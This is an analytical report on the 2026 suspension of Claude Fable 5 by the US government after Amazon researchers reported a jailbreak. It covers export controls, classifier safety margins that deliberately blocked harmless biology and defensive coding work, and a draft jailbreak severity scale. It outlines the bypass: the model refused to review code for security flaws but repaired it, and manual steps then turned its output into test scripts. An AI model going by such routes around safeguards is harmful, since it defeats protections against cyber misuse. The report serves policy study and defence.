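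Such a standard works only if it covers the models attackers would switch to. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones. Stricter rules for closed models alone would still limit misuse of abilities that open models lack, but they would prevent less harm as open models caught up.

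## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

A developer mostly considers its own losses from a jailbreak, but a government can make those losses much larger by forcing the product off the market. The US government did this to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released it. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that prompted the order gave attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models.

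### From launch to return

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private testers had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, citing a person close to the company, that the government had approved the release.

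Most of what is known about the next three days comes from unnamed sources. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of 11 June about a report in which its researchers described getting past the safeguards. At least five other companies called. Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat.

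At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, imposing export controls. Anthropic would need a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. (Willison 2026).

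Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the National Security Agency found its changes inadequate and prompted more. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 19 days offline. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

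### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris is one of the few outsiders who have read the Amazon report. She founded the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounties. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion, though she says Anthropic is not paying her.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, because people who protect software have to find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works. She argues that Anthropic could not block this without making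 the model worse at defence.

Anthropic describes a slightly more serious result, in which Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

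Administration officials gave a much more alarming account. They said the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article gives no technical evidence for this claim, which does not match what Moussouris read.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that this demonstration gave attackers nothing new. But weaker models are most likely to succeed on flaws that are already public or were planted for a test. The comparison is therefore less informative about what the same technique would have produced on well-tested software with undiscovered flaws, where Fable 5's advantage should be greatest. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Fable 5's unique abilities, but outsiders cannot verify this.

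### The government's case for acting

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Both sides may be describing the same conversation. Anthropic thought the finding was trivial and kept the model online, which officials could have taken as a refusal.

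In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on a risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked who had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

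Officials had good reasons to worry on that Friday. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Anthropic had withheld an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities. A technique that starts with a harmless task might also work on a harmful one, and nobody could rule that out in an afternoon. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous if it works in a high-risk subject.

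Suppose officials saw a 1% chance that the technique worked on harder targets, and expected $10 billion of damage from each week of access if it did. The expected damage from leaving the model online would be $100 million a week. If Fable 5 earned $100 million a month, a week's suspension would cost Anthropic about $23 million. Users would lose something too, but a pause could still be worthwhile. If further testing cut the chance to 0.1%, the expected damage would fall to $10 million a week, and the suspension would do more harm than good. This reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than one of almost three weeks, unless the government found something in its tests that it has not made public.

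Export controls were also an odd way to stop a jailbreak, because they restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. The unnamed official told Axios that Lutnick confirmed to Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline. If so, the government used export controls to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans.

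The law may not allow this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail, because existing rules do not treat supplying a finished program as a release, even though people can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

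Some critics also suspected the government's motives. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that this hostility raised questions about whether the order reflected "objective national security concerns or something else". The dispute makes it more plausible that the government overreacted, but it does not show that there was no risk.

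### Why Fable 5 refused harmless work

Anthropic had expected complaints about Fable 5's safeguards to come mainly from users who found them too strict. It had deliberately set a large "safety margin", so the classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

In a later post about these classifiers, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station.
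- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign use, such as debugging, installing security updates and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic wants to block the first two groups. The margin also covers much of the third and a little of the fourth, because a classifier that blocked only requests clearly in the first two would miss attackers who make their requests look innocent.

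Suppose a million coding requests a day include 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a narrow margin stops 90 of the harmful requests and also blocks 500 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it stops 98 but blocks 8,500 harmless ones, which is 1,000 more harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. The wider margin is worthwhile if that harmful request would have led to a hospital shutdown, but not if it would have produced a clumsy phishing page.

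Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 because the model was more dangerous and the company did not want to hold back the whole release while it made the classifiers more precise. The margin was largest in biology, where, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all questions blocked because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People who wanted help with programming or accounting got the model sooner, but it was less useful to biologists and security engineers.

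A large margin also creates more jailbreaks for people to report. GPT-5.5 would find the flaws in the Amazon report without any trick, so nobody would call that a jailbreak, but getting the same answer from Fable 5 counted as a bypass because its safeguards blocked a direct request. If governments respond to reported bypasses without considering how harmful the answers are, they will tend to punish the more cautious developer. A developer could protect itself by narrowing its margin, but then its classifiers would miss more real attacks.

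### What the fix achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, the change flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more.

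The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. It is much less informative about new techniques, or about versions of the same one altered to evade the classifier.

Even perfect blocking might have prevented very little harm. Requests blocked on Fable 5 go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. An attacker who triggers the new classifier could therefore get the same result from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. An attacker could also use Kimi K2.7 instead, which US export controls on Anthropic do not affect.

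The classifier might still be useful if it also blocks related techniques that would have given users access to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities. CAISI and the National Security Agency may have had this in mind when they asked for more changes. Anthropic has not published a test of whether the classifier blocks such techniques, and reports only that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

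Moussouris thought the fix confirmed her warning that blocking the reported behaviour would get in defenders' way. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they will get a weaker model whenever the classifier wrongly flags their work. She was right about the effect on defenders, but wrong to say that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, since Anthropic says it now blocks nearly all of it.

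### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute prompted Anthropic to draft a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they cannot lower it. If the jailbreak adds no capability, they stop at CJS-0.

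Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends heavily on timing. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have been serious, but the same discovery today would score zero because every security scanner already detects it.

The table applies the four criteria to the Fable 5 jailbreak, first using the evidence from Anthropic and Moussouris and then assuming that the officials who spoke to Fox Business were right.

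| Criterion | What earns a high score | Evidence from Anthropic and Moussouris | If the officials were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | None, because weaker models did the same work | Very high |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Several vulnerabilities, but only routine defensive tasks | High |
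| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs little effort or skill with language models | Fairly low, because it took several manual steps | Unclear |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low at first, then high once the press described it | The same |

On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the last three rows. On the officials' account, it would probably be high or critical. Under this scale, most of the argument therefore depends on whether other available models can do the same work, which testers can check. If both sides had accepted that test on 12 June, they could have run it over a weekend.

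They would still have had to agree on who applied the scale. Anthropic helped write it after a dispute in which the company had a large stake, and the Fable 5 jailbreak gets the lowest rating based on Anthropic's own finding about weaker models. The rule against lowering a score makes it harder for a developer to play down bad news, but it doesn't apply if the developer judges the capability gain to be zero. An independent body such as CAISI would have to make that judgement for governments to trust the result.

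Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework has similar features. These drafts are a step towards common terms, but they do not oblige a government to use them before ordering a recall.

Anthropic has itself started to describe jailbreaks by severity. In June it said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for a successor, Fable 5.1. If "critical" means what it does in the draft, the September statement does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks, so the two claims are not equivalent.

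### How Anthropic relaxed the safeguards

Anthropic began narrowing the classifiers' safety margin within weeks of Fable 5's return. On 7 August it announced new biology classifiers that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifiers' constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained them on it. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results or study for a biology course, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

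These remaining restrictions are easier to defend than the new cyber classifier. Anthropic's assessments suggest that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, blocked attackers cannot switch to another model, and the restrictions prevent more harm for each legitimate request they wrongly refuse.

Anthropic changed its cyber safeguards in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect them to intervene about 60% less often per session than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what the June classifier was supposed to prevent. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing still go to weaker models. Anthropic also began to phase out the unpopular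 30-day data retention rule for business customers by letting them store the records needed for safety monitoring on their own systems.

Anthropic went from blocking more of this work to allowing much of it in only about two months. Other models had also improved over the summer, so Fable gave its users less of an advantage in finding vulnerabilities, and the severity scale implies that a developer should then relax its safeguards. But in June, weaker models could already do the work in the Amazon report. For that behaviour at least, Anthropic seems to have ended up close to Moussouris's position. Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1, so the September figures may not describe the current safeguards.

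### What the threat of suspension does to priorities

A developer can have good commercial reasons to deploy a safeguard even if it prevents no attacks. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month and handles 10 million coding requests a day. A new classifier sends an extra 1% of those requests to a weaker model, losing the developer 10 cents of goodwill on each. The classifier then costs $3.65 million a year, while another 19-day suspension would cost about $63 million. The classifier would save the developer money on average if it reduced the chance of such a suspension that year by more than about six percentage points.

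Users do worse, losing $36.5 million a year if each downgraded answer wastes a minute of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Some of that time would have gone into fixing security flaws.

Other companies noticed the suspension. When Fable 5 returned, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it had daily technical discussions with the government, a source told Axios. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. Under that order, a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Moussouris expects the pressure to make every American developer block too much, for fear of being the next to face controls.

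Anthropic also promised the government that it would set up teams to work on government priorities, assign technical staff to help official testers, provide computing power for their research, and monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. Some of this could make users safer. If officials test a model and its safeguards before launch, they can raise a problem while the developer still has time to investigate it, and hundreds of millions of people need not lose access because of a disagreement about severity. But the same engineers could have been looking for universal jailbreaks, making the classifiers more precise or protecting the model's weights. Anthropic now has to respond quickly to a reported bypass even when its own tests suggest that this other work would prevent more harm.
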